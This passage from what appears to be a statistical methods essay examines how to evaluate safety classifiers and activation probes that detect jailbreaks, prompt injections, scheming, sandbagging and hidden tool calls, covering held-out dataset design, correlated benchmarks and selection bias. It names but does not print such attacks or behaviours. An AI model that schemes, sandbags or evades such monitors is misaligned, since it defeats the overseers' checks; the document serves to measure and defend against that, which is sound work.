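| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
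| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

(The smallest model's two AUCs imply a gap of 16.9 points, slightly more than Fomin reports.) Under cross-validation, the four models look almost equally good, with Qwen-3.5-2B slightly ahead of Llama. With whole datasets withheld, the Qwen probes are clearly worse.

Some of the gap may come from pooling the scores of 17 different probes. Pooling lowered the AUC of David and colleagues' two linear probes by about two points, and a similar drop here would explain about a fifth of the gap for Llama.

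The accuracy figures don't depend on pooling. Six of the datasets have an official test split. Fomin trained probes on the remaining data from those six datasets, then scored them on the test splits. He calls these splits held-out test sets, although each comes from the same source as some of the training examples.

| Dataset | Accuracy on official test split (%) | Accuracy with dataset withheld (%) | Gap (points) |
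|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Jayavibhav | 94.5 | 69.1 | 25.4 |
| Mosscap | 99.5 | 79.4 | 20.1 |
| Qualifire | 95.8 | 77.8 | 18.0 |
| Enron | 99.2 | 82.6 | 16.6 |
| Deepset | 80.2 | 77.7 | 2.5 |
| SafeGuard | 97.9 | 96.7 | 1.2 |

A probe has almost the same accuracy on Deepset as on Qualifire when each is held out of training, but for different reasons. Qualifire is easy for a probe trained on it and much harder for one that wasn't. Deepset is hard for both, and the 2.5-point gap between the two probes could be chance because the test split has only 116 texts.

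What is held out can also change how methods compare. *Geometry-Lite* (2026) tests probes on seven safety benchmarks and nine models. When training and test data come from the same benchmarks, a probe that learns an optimized boundary at each layer of the model clearly outperforms one that uses only the average activations of safe and unsafe text. When the test benchmark is absent from training, both reach a pooled AUC of 0.889. The paper suggests that optimized boundaries fit familiar data more closely, while class averages lose less performance when the benchmark changes.

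### Recognizing the dataset instead of the attack

Fomin suspects that a probe does so much better on familiar datasets partly because it recognizes the dataset, a suspicion that also motivated his seven remedies. Most of his datasets contain only one class, so a probe that recognizes the Enron archive, for example, can label the text harmless on that basis alone. His classifier for naming the source dataset was right 89% of the time from the raw activations and 96.6% of the time from the features of a sparse autoencoder. Always guessing BIPIA, the largest dataset, would be right about 14% of the time.

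This shows that the information is available, which is hardly surprising when one dataset contains emails and another contains trivia questions. Whether the probe uses it is a separate matter. Fomin's test for that looks at how the weight on each feature changes when he removes a dataset from training. If w_j is the weight of feature j in the full classifier and w_j^(−i) is its weight without dataset i, then

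retention of feature j = the smallest value of w_j^(−i) / w_j over all datasets i.

A retention near 1 means the feature matters about equally whichever dataset is missing. A retention near zero means its weight depended on one dataset, and a negative retention means its weight changed sign. Among the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 had a retention below 0.5, and one kept only 3% of its weight without the Jayavibhav dataset. The 0.5 cutoff is arbitrary, and the share of features below the cutoff rises from 14% to 56% as it moves from 0.3 to 0.7.

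Removing all 14 features lowered pooled AUC by only 0.1 points, because other features replaced them. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that these shortcuts cause the gap. The gap also appears in datasets with both classes. On five of them, all but BIPIA, it averages 12.5 points of accuracy, weighted by size, so single-class datasets can't fully explain it.

### Withholding a whole category

Leave-one-dataset-out testing still trains the probe on siblings. To measure how much they help, Fomin also withheld whole categories, a procedure he calls leave-one-category-out:

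| Category | Accuracy, one dataset withheld (%) | Accuracy, whole category withheld (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful requests (AdvBench, HarmBench) | 71.1 | 44.6 | −26.5 |
| Jailbreaks (WildJailbreak, yanismiraoui) | 70.8 | 69.8 | −1.0 |
| Indirect injection (BIPIA, InjecAgent, LLMail) | 62.3 | 61.6 | −0.7 |
| Benign text (five datasets) | 94.2 | 90.5 | −3.7 |

Overall accuracy falls by 2.6 points and pooled AUC by 2.8. (The 62.3% for indirect injection is 4.4 points below the figure in Fomin's main comparison, so the two analyses must have differed somehow, and the changes are more reliable than the levels.)

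The drop for harmful requests is ten times the overall drop. With both AdvBench and HarmBench held out, the probe still trains on jailbreaks, injections and password attacks but on no dataset devoted to plain harmful requests, and it misses more than half of them. Leave-one-dataset-out testing didn't reveal this because the two datasets lie close together in the model's activations, so training on one helped the probe detect requests from the other. A smaller training set can't explain the drop, since the two datasets together supply less than 1% of the examples.

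Indirect injection shows almost the opposite pattern. Withholding the category removes about half of the benchmark's malicious examples, yet overall accuracy on the category hardly changes. Within the category, however, accuracy on LLMail rose by 9.9 points. If the category figure weights datasets by size, BIPIA and InjecAgent must have lost about seven points on average. Fomin attributes the LLMail gain to the removal of a confusing signal from the other two datasets. Another possibility is that the probe flagged more text of every kind, which would also raise accuracy on a dataset like LLMail that contains only attacks. The probe's false positive rate would show whether this happened.

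False alarms on benign text rose from 5.8% to 9.5%. Prompts shared among the benign datasets may have kept the first figure low.

Fomin also reports a sign test over 16 datasets with p < 0.001. A p-value that small requires accuracy to change in the same direction on at least 15 of the 16, so LLMail was the only dataset on which accuracy improved.

### Fomin's case for the dataset level

Despite these results, Fomin prefers to hold out single datasets. He points out that accuracy varies more within categories than between them. It differs by 48 points between AdvBench and HarmBench, by 36 between InjecAgent and BIPIA, and by 23 between WildJailbreak and yanismiraoui. In his view, formatting, style and structure matter a great deal in addition to the method of attack, and results by category would not show this.

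The results for the seven attack datasets in those three categories support this observation. Average accuracy by category is 66.8%, 67.2% and 77.8%, and category explains only about 9% of the variance in accuracy. A single dataset could therefore badly misrepresent its category.

However, this argument is about what to report, which is a separate choice from what to withhold. A researcher can withhold both datasets of harmful requests and still publish a score for each, as Wei and colleagues did with FLAN's clusters. The variation within categories may also arise either because HarmBench is unlike the other datasets or because it is hard, as Deepset is. HarmBench has no official test split in Fomin's comparison, so we can't tell which from his results.

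Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, did separate the two. They trained a probe on one dataset of deceptive role-play and tested it on three other deception datasets. They call the datasets domains, but all four belong to one task family. AUC was 0.874 and 0.706 on two datasets about insider trading, and 0.606 on one about sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs below its ability. A probe trained on the sandbagging data reached 0.869. Sandbagging is therefore fairly easy to detect from the same activations, and most of the failure comes from the change of dataset. This supports Fomin's view that a new dataset can be a severe test even when the kind of harm is familiar.

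The held-out unit should match the claim, and results should be reported for every dataset. Fomin's procedure is right for a claim about new collections of known attacks. For a claim about new kinds of attack, the 71.1% for harmful requests is misleading, and the 44.6% is much closer to the right measure.

### Similar failures or diverse training

To test whether training on more kinds of failure makes a classifier better at detecting new ones, Feng and colleagues added MOOD's own test sets to the guard model's training data. Adding hidden tool calls raised recall on missing tools from 0.6% to 28.4%. Both sets involve deception about tools, though, so this may show only that the guard model recognized a failure similar to one it had trained on.

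Feng and colleagues compared two ways of using the six other sets to separate the effect of training on a similar set from the effect of training on diverse sets. For a given test set, they first trained six guard models, each on the original data plus one of the other sets. They counted a conversation as caught if any of the six models flagged it, and called this combined result the union. They then trained one guard model on all six sets together. If a scheming conversation resembles the jailbreaks, the model trained on jailbreaks should catch it, so the union would include it. Any further improvement in the model trained on all six sets must come from combining them.

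These are the results for Gemma 2 9B, as recall in percent:

| Held-out task | Original guard model | Best single addition | Union of six models | One model, all six sets |
|---|---:|---|---:|---:|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3 | 59.9 (insecure code) | 68.6 | 61.2 |
| Missing tools | 0.6 | 28.4 (hidden tool calls) | 28.4 | 30.7 |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8 | 20.8 (jailbreaks) | 23.5 | 40.7 |
| Insecure code | 0.0 | 0.3 (hidden tool calls) | 0.4 | 1.9 |
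| Scheming | 37.1 | 57.5 (jailbreaks) | 58.4 | 81.6 |
| Sycophancy | 49.9 | 56.1 (controlling) | 58.8 | 58.2 |
| Controlling | 82.7 | 87.0 (jailbreaks) | 90.7 | 88.5 |

Training on everything together beats the union by 23.2 points on scheming and 17.2 on hidden tool calls. It trails the union by an average of 1.3 points on the other five tasks. Feng and colleagues conclude that diversity helps with some failures but not reliably.

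The comparison puts diversity at a disadvantage because the union can raise more false alarms than the single model. Each of the union's six models has its own threshold, set to flag 1% of familiar safe conversations, so together they could flag up to 6%, while the single model flags 1%. Doubling the original guard model's rate from 1% to 2% raised its average recall by 5.3 points, so the union's small leads on sycophancy and controlling could easily come from extra false alarms. A fairer test would tighten the six thresholds until the union also flagged 1%.

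Results with the other base models still warrant caution. With all six base models, the combined model beats the union on scheming, by 4.7 to 34.1 points, but loses on the controlling set. Its lead averages about one point across all seven tasks and six base models. With Qwen2.5 32B, adding hidden tool calls alone gave 27.6% recall on missing tools, but adding all six sets gave only 7.3%, apparently because the extra variety diluted the one set that helped.

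Training on diverse failures looks better when compared with the detectors of unfamiliar text. For Gemma 2 9B, the models trained on six other failures average 51.8% recall on the seventh, compared with 39.2% for upgrade A and 31.3% for the original guard model. Some of that advantage comes from training on closely related failures, which a developer facing a new kind of failure wouldn't have. On insecure code, which has no closely related failure in MOOD, recall is 1.9%, about the same as upgrade B's 1.8%.

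The experiment also shows that grouping failures by apparent similarity can be wrong. The two tool-deception sets look like one family, and the results for missing tools support this, since adding any single set other than hidden tool calls raised recall to no more than 2.4%. But recall on hidden tool calls was highest after adding jailbreaks (20.8%), ahead of missing tools (12.3%). With Gemma 2 27B the order reverses, at 2.4% for jailbreaks and 26.4% for missing tools. Which failures belong together depends partly on the model, so even a grouping based on measured transfer might not hold for another classifier.

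### New interfaces and new policies

The same harm can reach a classifier in different forms. For example, a leak of private data might appear as a user's request, a tool call in an agent's log, or a message between two agents. In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) treat this form, the interface, as what changes between training and testing. They had a language model rewrite 1,000 safety cases from public datasets as conversations, agent logs and logs of several agents working together. They then fine-tuned a small guard model, Qwen3Guard 0.6B, on all the versions. Part of the training objective rewarded the model for representing different versions of the same case similarly.

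They tested it on three benchmarks that contributed nothing to this training. ATBench contains long logs of agents using tools. In PolicyGuardBench and DynaBench, each example comes with a written policy, and the classifier has to judge whether the behaviour breaks it. The scores are F1:

| Benchmark | Original guard model | UniGuard | What is new |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| ATBench | 9.8 | 66.4 | The format of the agent log |
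| PolicyGuardBench | 4.3 | 64.8 | The policy |
| DynaBench | 56.7 | 74.9 | The policy |

The mean gain is 45.1 points, but the training data included thousands of synthetic agent logs, so ATBench is new only in its log format. Pham and colleagues distinguish five kinds of novelty: an interface missing from training, a new format for a familiar interface, a new policy, a new combination of familiar elements, and a new kind of harm. They make no claim about new kinds of harm.

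The original model has an average F1 of 23.6, and the full method raises it to 68.7. Plain fine-tuning on the same data, without the objective that aligns versions or the one that calibrates confidence, reaches 55.7. About 32 of the 45 points gained therefore come from training on these cases in these forms.

Pham and colleagues also retrained the model several times, leaving out one type of text each time. Removing the single-agent logs lowered F1 on ATBench by only four points, but multi-agent logs were still in the training data, just as AdvBench was when Fomin withheld HarmBench. To test whether the model can handle an interface it wasn't trained on, Pham and colleagues would have to remove both kinds of log at once.

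The main training data contained no written policies, so the other two benchmarks are a stronger test of novelty. In a further experiment, Pham and colleagues added training examples with policies from PolicyGuardBench. F1 rose by 5.5 points on that benchmark but by only 0.4 on DynaBench. A researcher who tested only on PolicyGuardBench might have concluded that the model had become better at following policies in general.

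F1 also makes the size of these gains hard to interpret. If half the examples in a benchmark are unsafe, a classifier that flags everything has an F1 of 66.7, slightly above UniGuard's score on ATBench and PolicyGuardBench. The original model's very low scores there show that it flagged almost none of the unsafe examples. Recall and the false positive rate would show how much of the improvement comes from distinguishing safe from unsafe examples more accurately and how much comes from flagging more examples overall.

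### The price of a coarser unit

Holding out larger units supports stronger claims but leaves fewer results. Fomin has 17 datasets but compares only three categories of attack. Even if a new method improved on all three, a two-sided sign test would give a p-value of 0.25. With three results, a 95% prediction interval extends about 5.0 standard deviations on either side of the mean, compared with 2.2 for 17 results. A developer may have to choose between a fairly precise answer about new datasets and an imprecise one about new kinds of attack. Counting the datasets within a held-out family as independent results would not solve this, because they are related.

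Coarser units do save computing, since four categories need only four training runs instead of 17.

The results also depend on how the datasets are grouped. Fomin counts InjecAgent as indirect injection when he holds out categories, but his comparison with commercial classifiers lists injection through tools as a separate category. Under the second grouping, a probe tested on InjecAgent would still have been trained on BIPIA and LLMail. Researchers could pick whichever grouping gave the better result, so they should choose one before seeing the results.

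*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) provides a taxonomy that can help in choosing what to hold out. It sorts jailbreaks into families, categories and finer "leaves" by how they get past a model's safety controls, with rules meant to assign each attack to exactly one place. The first release covers at least one leaf in each of eight categories. Leaving out one category at a time would give eight results, enough for a sign test to reach significance if all eight agree. But the taxonomy can't support a claim about new kinds of harm, because it sorts by mechanism and would put a role-play prompt about weapons in the same group as one about fraud. MLCommons also keeps its list of attacks secret, which makes it harder for developers to train on them but prevents outsiders from checking how closely they resemble public ones.

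If the budget allows, researchers can test at both levels and publish the difference for each family. In Fomin's results the difference is one point for jailbreaks, so the dataset-level score is a reasonable estimate of how a probe would perform if it had trained on no other jailbreak dataset. For harmful requests the difference is 26.5 points, so a claim about new kinds of attack should be based on the lower score.

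## Counting related datasets as separate evidence

Results on similar datasets are not independent evidence that a classifier generalizes. Suppose a researcher withholds every jailbreak from training and then tests the classifier on five jailbreak datasets. If the datasets contain similar attacks, a classifier that does well on one will probably do well on the rest, so the five results provide less evidence than results on five unrelated kinds of attack would.

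Treating related results as independent is known as a unit-of-analysis error. *GYROval* (2026), a study of cultural values in language models, applies the ecologist Hurlbert's term for it, pseudoreplication, to repeated measurements of one experimental unit. An extreme case is the evaluation set in *KinyaMed* (2026), which has 17,942 rows built from nine sentences. Resampling the rows would show how much a score might change with other versions of the same nine sentences, which few readers want to know.

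*Meta-regression with Dependent Effect Size Estimates* (Hedges, 2010) describes two ways results can be related. The true effects may be similar, as when two datasets contain the same kind of attack. The sampling errors may also be correlated, as when two datasets contain the same harmful requests in different languages. In MOOD, the sampling errors are correlated across all seven test sets because each monitor uses the same threshold on all of them.

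### The design effect

The variance of an average includes a covariance term for every pair of tasks. Longjohn and colleagues point out that leaving these terms out understates the variance when results are positively correlated. The formula becomes simple if there are N datasets in families of n, all gains have the same variance σ², and any two gains in the same family have correlation ρ:

variance of the mean gain = (σ²/N) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

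The second factor is the design effect. Dividing the number of datasets by it gives the effective number of independent datasets. For 20 datasets in four families of five, with ρ = 0.6,

design effect = 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.6 = 3.4

effective number = 20/3.4 = 5.9.

The 20 datasets carry about as much information as six independent ones. A standard error calculated without accounting for the families is too small by a factor of about 1.8 (√3.4).

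Adding more datasets to the same families helps very little:

| Families | Datasets in each | Total datasets | Effective number at ρ = 0.6 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 5 | 20 | 5.9 |
| 4 | 20 | 80 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 2 | 20 | 12.5 |

With four families, the effective number of datasets cannot exceed 4/0.6, or about 6.7. For a total of 20 datasets, choosing two from each of ten families provides about twice as much information as choosing five from each of four.

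The correlation can be very high. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, builds about 45 questions from each of its rules. The correlation between questions on the same rule is about 0.90, so the design effect is about 40 and the benchmark provides only as much information as roughly 130 independent questions. Its top three models score within a point of one another. When each rule counts as one observation, the difference is not significant in any of the four closest comparisons between top models.

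Researchers seldom know ρ in advance, so *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) recommends using the number of independent groups as the main sample size. In the example above, that would be four instead of six. This choice is cautious, but it doesn't require guessing ρ.

### The same families or new ones

Whether the correlation matters depends on the claim. If a developer wants to estimate the average gain on new datasets from the same four families, the families are fixed, and only the variation within them adds uncertainty. If the developer wants to estimate the average gain across families in general, including untested ones, the four families are themselves a small sample.

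Suppose the mean gain over the 20 datasets is 6 points and the true gains have a standard deviation of 8 points. With ρ = 0.6, that is 6.2 points between families and 5.1 points within them. If the test sets are large enough for sampling error to be negligible, the intervals for the average gain are:

| What the interval assumes | Standard error (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---:|---:|
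| The claim covers only these four families | 1.1 | 3.6 to 8.4 |
| All 20 datasets are independent | 1.8 | 2.3 to 9.7 |
| The claim covers families in general | 3.3 | −4.5 to 16.5 |

A researcher who ignores the families would get the middle interval, which is too wide for the first claim and far too narrow for the second.

The US standards agency NIST draws a similar distinction for individual questions in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026). Benchmark accuracy is accuracy on the questions in the benchmark, while generalized accuracy is accuracy on the wider set of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A paper that claims a safety classifier generalizes is usually making a claim about generalized accuracy.

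### Three methods from meta-analysis

Meta-analysts have this problem whenever one study reports several effects, such as a drug's effect on pain after one month and after six. Here a family of datasets takes the place of a study, and the effects are the gains on its datasets. There are three common solutions:

| Method | Inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Average within families first | The gain on each dataset and its family | One gain per family, then an overall mean and interval |
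| Three-level model | The gain, standard error and family for each dataset | An overall mean, and separate spreads between and within families |
| Robust variance estimation | The same, plus a rough guess about how the gains are related | An overall mean, with a standard error that remains valid if the guess is wrong |

The simplest method is to average the gains within each family and then analyse those averages as if each family were a single task. This doesn't require estimating ρ, because any similarity within a family is already reflected in how much the family averages vary. The method also works with few families, in that the interval becomes suitably wide. With four families, the multiplier from the t-distribution is 3.18, compared with 2.09 for 20 independent datasets. However, averaging hides differences within families, such as a large gain on one jailbreak dataset and a loss on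 another.

A three-level model keeps those differences. The levels are the examples, the datasets and the families. It extends the basic random-effects model by giving each family its own deviation. For dataset i in family j,

observed gain = μ + a_j + b_ij + e_ij,

where a_j is the family's deviation from the overall mean μ, b_ij is the dataset's deviation from its family, and e_ij is sampling error. The standard deviations of a_j and b_ij are the two spreads, τ_F and τ_D, and

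ρ = τ_F² / (τ_F² + τ_D²)

is the correlation between true gains in the same family. The model can also make two different predictions. For a new dataset in a familiar family, it can use what the other datasets showed about that family. For a new family it has only the overall mean, so the range is wider.

With few families, however, τ_F is hard to estimate. Four families supply only four deviations, so the estimate may be zero by chance, which would make the datasets look independent. A Bayesian version can reduce this problem by starting from a plausible range for τ_F, although the result then depends partly on that range. HiBayES, a framework from the UK's AI Security Institute, fits multilevel Bayesian models to evaluation results. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) uses similar models to decide when an evaluation has collected enough data.

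Hedges, Tipton and Johnson (2010), in *Robust variance estimation in metaregression with dependent effect size estimates*, introduced the third method for cases where nobody knows how the effects are related. It estimates the uncertainty from how far whole families fall from the overall mean. For a simple average M of N gains,

standard error = (1/N) × √(sum over families of (sum of δ_i − M within the family)²).

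If the gains in a family all lie on the same side of the mean, their deviations add up and the standard error grows. If they lie on both sides, the deviations partly cancel.

The guess about the relationship, called the working model, only affects how much weight each gain receives. A poor guess makes the estimate less precise but doesn't invalidate the standard error. The two original working models allowed for either similar true effects or correlated sampling errors. In *Meta-analysis with Robust Variance Estimation*, Pustejovsky and Tipton (2021) added one that allows for both, and they expect it to be the first choice in many analyses. A researcher can use it to estimate the two spreads and still have the protection of robust standard errors.

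Robust variance estimation works badly with few families unless the researcher corrects for the small number. The simulations of Hedges, Tipton and Johnson suggested that 20 to 40 studies may be enough for accurate results. MOOD has only seven test sets. If they are divided into two groups (unfamiliar prompts and strange responses), the uncorrected formula gives upgrade A's mean gain a standard error of 1.6 points, compared with 3.4 if all seven sets are treated as independent. The 1.6 figure is unreliable because the two groups' total deviations from the mean must be equal and opposite, so they give almost no information about how much groups vary. *Small sample adjustments for robust variance estimation with meta-regression* (2015) describes corrections for this problem, but they can't make up for having too few families.

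Ignoring the relationships is still worse in most cases. *Assessing meta-regression methods* compared the standard method with three-level models and robust variance estimation on simulated data. The standard method produced too many false positives, although its effect estimates were nearly unbiased under most conditions. All three solutions also assume that results from different families are unrelated, so none of them would correct for MOOD's shared thresholds.

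### Clustered standard errors for language models

The robust formula also works one level down, for examples within a dataset. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends it, under the name of clustered standard errors, whenever a benchmark's questions come in related groups. Miller, a researcher at Anthropic, compared clustered with ordinary standard errors on three benchmarks. The last column below is a rough estimate of the correlation within groups, worked out from the design effect formula:

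| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Clustered error divided by ordinary error | Implied ρ |
|---|---:|---|---:|---:|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 reading passages | 3.05 | 0.5 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 mathematics problems, each in several languages | 1.88 | 0.3 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 reading passages | 1.10 | 0.1 |

DROP and RACE-H both have several questions about each passage, but ignoring this grouping matters far more for DROP because its groups are larger and its questions more closely related.

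Safety datasets often contain groups of related prompts, because researchers generate many prompts from one template or rewrite one harmful request in several ways. Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that if certification requires no harmful responses to 299 prompts, a model with a 1% harm rate has less than a 5% chance of passing. AdvBench, with 520 prompts, is large enough if the prompts are approximately independent. If they came in groups of five with a correlation of 0.6 within each group, they would be worth only about 153 independent prompts.

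Miller also gives a version for comparing two models on the same questions. For two monitors, each conversation would score +1 if only the new monitor caught it, −1 if only the old one did, and 0 otherwise. The clustered standard error of the average score is then the standard error of the gain. It accounts for related conversations and for the two monitors judging the same ones. *evalci* (2026) provides Miller's methods as a Python library, so applying them takes little extra work.

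Clustered standard errors have the same weakness with few groups as robust variance estimation. *GYROval* cites a standard minimum of about 50 groups and warns that with 11 to 20, tests at the 5% level give false positives 8% to 12% of the time. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) replied directly to Miller in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints*. In their simulations of small benchmarks with related questions, neither ordinary nor clustered intervals contained the true score as often as they should. They recommend Bayesian intervals from a model that includes the groups. NIST instead demonstrates generalized linear mixed models, which separate variation between questions from a model's inconsistency on the same question. These give narrower intervals than simple averages but depend on more assumptions.

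A safety benchmark may have thousands of conversations, so clustered standard errors often work well within each dataset. But there are rarely more than ten families. For claims about new families, averaging within each family first is usually better, because its behaviour in small samples is easy to understand.

### MOOD with related test sets combined

Feng and colleagues acknowledge that some of MOOD's test sets are similar. They designed the sets to differ from the training data, without requiring them to differ from one another. The two tool-deception sets, for example, could count as a single result. Upgrade A's average gain on the two is (0.1 − 0.6)/2 = −0.25 points, and the overall mean becomes

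(23.7 − 0.25 + 0.6 + 14.3 + 10.0 + 7.0)/6 = +9.2.

Another option is to give equal weight to the paper's two groups. Upgrade A gains an average of 5.95 points on the four sets with unfamiliar prompts and 10.4 on the three with strange responses, for a mean of 8.2.

| Units | Mean gain of A | 95% interval for A | Mean gain of B | 95% interval for B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Seven test sets | +7.9 | −0.4 to 16.2 | +6.8 | 1.3 to 12.3 |
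| Six, with the tool sets combined | +9.2 | −0.2 to 18.7 | +7.3 | 0.8 to 13.8 |
| Two groups | +8.2 | −20.3 to 36.7 | +6.8 | 3.8 to 9.7 |

Combining the tool sets raises upgrade A's mean because A gains nothing on either, and the two results now count as one. It also increases A's lead over B from 1.1 to 1.9 points. The intervals widen slightly, but the conclusion about each upgrade stays the same.

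The last row shows why two groups are too few. Upgrade B happens to have almost the same average gain in both groups, 7.0 and 6.5 points, so the interval from two groups is narrower than the one from seven test sets. This coincidence is no reason to think that discarding most of the detail made the estimate more precise.

A researcher should also decide which sets are related before looking at the gains. How the builders made the data is a better basis for grouping sets than similar gains. The scheming, sycophancy and controlling sets might form a family, since their prompts all come from HH-RLHF. Upgrade A gains almost nothing on both insecure code and the tool sets, but this is a poor reason to put them in the same family.

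### How similar are related datasets?

Published evidence on ρ for safety classifiers conflicts. *Poly-Guard* tested 19 guard models in eight domains, three of them divided into subdomains, and found that the models' relative performance was consistent within each domain. Fomin found ranges of 23 to 48 points within his attack categories, larger than the differences between the category averages.

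One comparison from *Poly-Guard* shows the consistency clearly. These are the differences in F1 between the smaller Granite Guardian and WildGuard, with positive numbers in Granite Guardian's favour:

| Domain | Difference in each subdomain (points) | Average |
|---|---|---:|
| Social media | −4.9, −3.8, −4.1 | −4.3 |
| General regulation | +11.3, +11.8 | +11.6 |
| Human resources | +3.1, +7.0 | +5.1 |
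| Finance | +3.9 | +3.9 |
| Law | +3.8 | +3.8 |
| Education | +10.6 | +10.6 |
| Code generation | +8.8 | +8.8 |
| Cybersecurity | +4.8 | +4.8 |

Granite Guardian wins nine of the table's 12 comparisons when each is counted separately, for a sign-test p-value of 0.15. All three losses are in social media, so when the results are grouped by domain, it wins seven of eight, with a p-value of 0.07, and its mean lead rises from 4.4 to 5.5 points. Grouping strengthens the evidence for a gain here because the related results were losses, though it usually weakens such evidence.

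The correlation within domains is about 0.95 for this pair. Among the four strongest models from different developers, it is between 0.7 and 0.95 for five of the six pairs. For the sixth, LLM Guard and WildGuard, it is estimated at zero. LLM Guard is 8.1 points better than WildGuard on violations of the GDPR, the European data protection law, but 5.8 points worse on violations of the EU AI Act. The correlation estimates are rough because only three domains have more than one subdomain.

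Fomin's findings can also be true, partly because he measured how accurate one kind of probe is on each dataset, whereas *Poly-Guard* describes how models compare with one another. If HarmBench is harder than AdvBench for every classifier, accuracy will differ widely between the two even if a new method gains the same amount on both. *Poly-Guard* also reports such differences, with LLM Guard's F1 at 50.8 on the EU AI Act and 74.5 on the GDPR.

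This can't be the whole explanation, because gains also vary within Fomin's categories. Compared with the standard probe, his neural network gains 1.1 points on InjecAgent but loses 25.6 on LLMail, although both contain indirect injections. How the researchers obtained their data probably matters more. *Poly-Guard* generated all its text with one pipeline, using the same methods and formats. Fomin collected datasets from different teams, in formats as different as tool outputs and emails.

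If a common pipeline explains the consistency, it may also make *Poly-Guard*'s eight domains more alike than eight domains of real text would be. They would then provide fewer than eight independent results for a claim about text from other sources. Fomin similarly warns that when datasets share a methodology, his own procedure understates the drop in performance after deployment.

His comparison also has too few datasets to estimate ρ precisely. With seven datasets in three attack categories, the estimate for accuracy is zero, but the 95% interval extends to about 0.7, which doesn't rule out the value of 0.6 in the worked example.

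Training a probe on either AdvBench or HarmBench helps it detect the other, yet accuracy on the two differs by 48 points. The overlap in what they teach a classifier is a reason to withhold them together, but it doesn't show how strongly their test results are correlated.

Fomin's sign test for the effect of withholding whole categories treats 16 datasets as independent, which is doubtful. When he withheld the benign category, for example, the probe trained on none of the five benign datasets. If that made it flag more text overall, accuracy would fall on all five for the same reason. Accuracy fell in all four of the categories he reports, and a sign test on those four results gives p = 0.125, compared with p < 0.001 for the 16 datasets. The strength of the evidence probably lies between these figures, because the test on four categories ignores any independent information within them, while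 the test on 16 datasets treats every result as independent.

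## How the choice of tasks and settings shapes the result

Even 20 unrelated datasets would give a misleading result if the researchers had kept them because the new method did well on them. Researchers can introduce this bias when they choose which tasks to run, which results to report, and which version of the method to show. They can do this without being dishonest. For example, a team that tries seven layers of a model and publishes the best one may simply want a good probe.

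### Settings chosen with and without held-out results

Feng and colleagues set λ, the weight of each upgrade's detector, without using held-out data, so recall on MOOD's seven held-out sets is a fair test of that choice. They did use the 784 conversations in the familiar unsafe set to choose λ, so recall on that set is not a fair test.

When Fomin compared probes on four models, he picked the layer and token position for each model that had the highest accuracy across the held-out datasets, then reported results on those same datasets. This makes the results look too good, because the highest score is usually due partly to luck. If k settings are equally good and their measured scores vary independently with standard deviation s, the best score will on average be c_k × s too high. The constants are the same as for the expected minimum, so c_k is 1.35 for seven settings.

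Fomin's results for seven settings on Llama-3.1-8B show how large the effect can be. With equal weight for each dataset, layer 27 has the highest mean accuracy, 81.4%. If a researcher instead chooses the setting for each dataset using only the other 16, the mean falls to about 78%. The choice is still layer 27 for nearly every dataset, but for LLMail it is layer 31, read at the prompt's final token, which catches 29% of the LLMail attacks, compared with 84% for layer 27. This calculation is rough because the probes behind the other 16 scores had trained on LLMail. A strict version would retrain them without it.

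Fomin avoided the problem in his main analysis by deciding in advance to read the model's final layer at the last token of the user's message. He kept this default even though layer 27 did slightly better. The Llama result in the four-model comparison has the same AUC as this default, so the optimism probably affects only the other three models. This optimism also works against his conclusion, because inflated held-out scores make the gap between cross-validation and held-out testing look smaller.

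MOOD has a less clear-cut case. Feng and colleagues tried six versions of the Mahalanobis detector, which differ in the model that supplies the activations and in how they combine the tokens. Upgrade B uses the last version in this table:

| Source of activations | Recall on familiar unsafe set (%) | Mean gain on seven held-out tasks | Tasks improved |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Pretrained model, average of tokens | 90.9 | +0.6 | 3 |
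| Pretrained model, maximum over tokens | 91.1 | +1.3 | 4 |
| Pretrained model, last token | 90.8 | +0.7 | 4 |
| Guard model, average of tokens | 90.8 | +0.6 | 3 |
| Guard model, maximum over tokens | 90.8 | +2.1 | 4 |
| Guard model, last token | 91.3 | +6.8 | 7 |

Only the chosen version improves all seven tasks. Choosing by familiar recall would have led to the same version, but by a margin of one or two conversations. Still, its lead of 4.7 points over the next best version is too large to be mostly luck, and there was good reason to expect it because the guard model learns to classify from the last token. These six results are for Gemma 2 9B. On the other five base models, upgrade B's mean gain averages 5.6 points, and it improves five to seven tasks on each. Most of the benefit therefore carries over to other models, but not to other test sets.

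The choice of base model matters more when comparing the upgrades. Upgrade A has the larger mean gain on four of the six models, including the one in the paper's main table, and upgrade B has the larger gain on the other two.

Researchers also choose which version of the baseline to show. Fomin asked Llama-3.1-8B to judge whether prompts contained an attack, and compared several ways of asking with his probe:

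| Detector | Indirect injections detected (%) | Benign text flagged (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Judge, simple question | 11.0 | 1.4 |
| Judge, question that names indirect injection | 23.5 | 0.5 |
| Judge, with three examples | 46.0 | 3.5 |
| Judge, told to act as a security analyst | 93.0 | 18.9 |
| Probe | 68.2 | 3.4 |

The probe's gain is 57 points over the simple question but only 22 over the judge with three examples. The smaller figure is fairer because the probe and that judge have almost equal false positive rates. A weak baseline can inflate a gain as much as careful tuning of the new method can.

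### The best probe for each dataset

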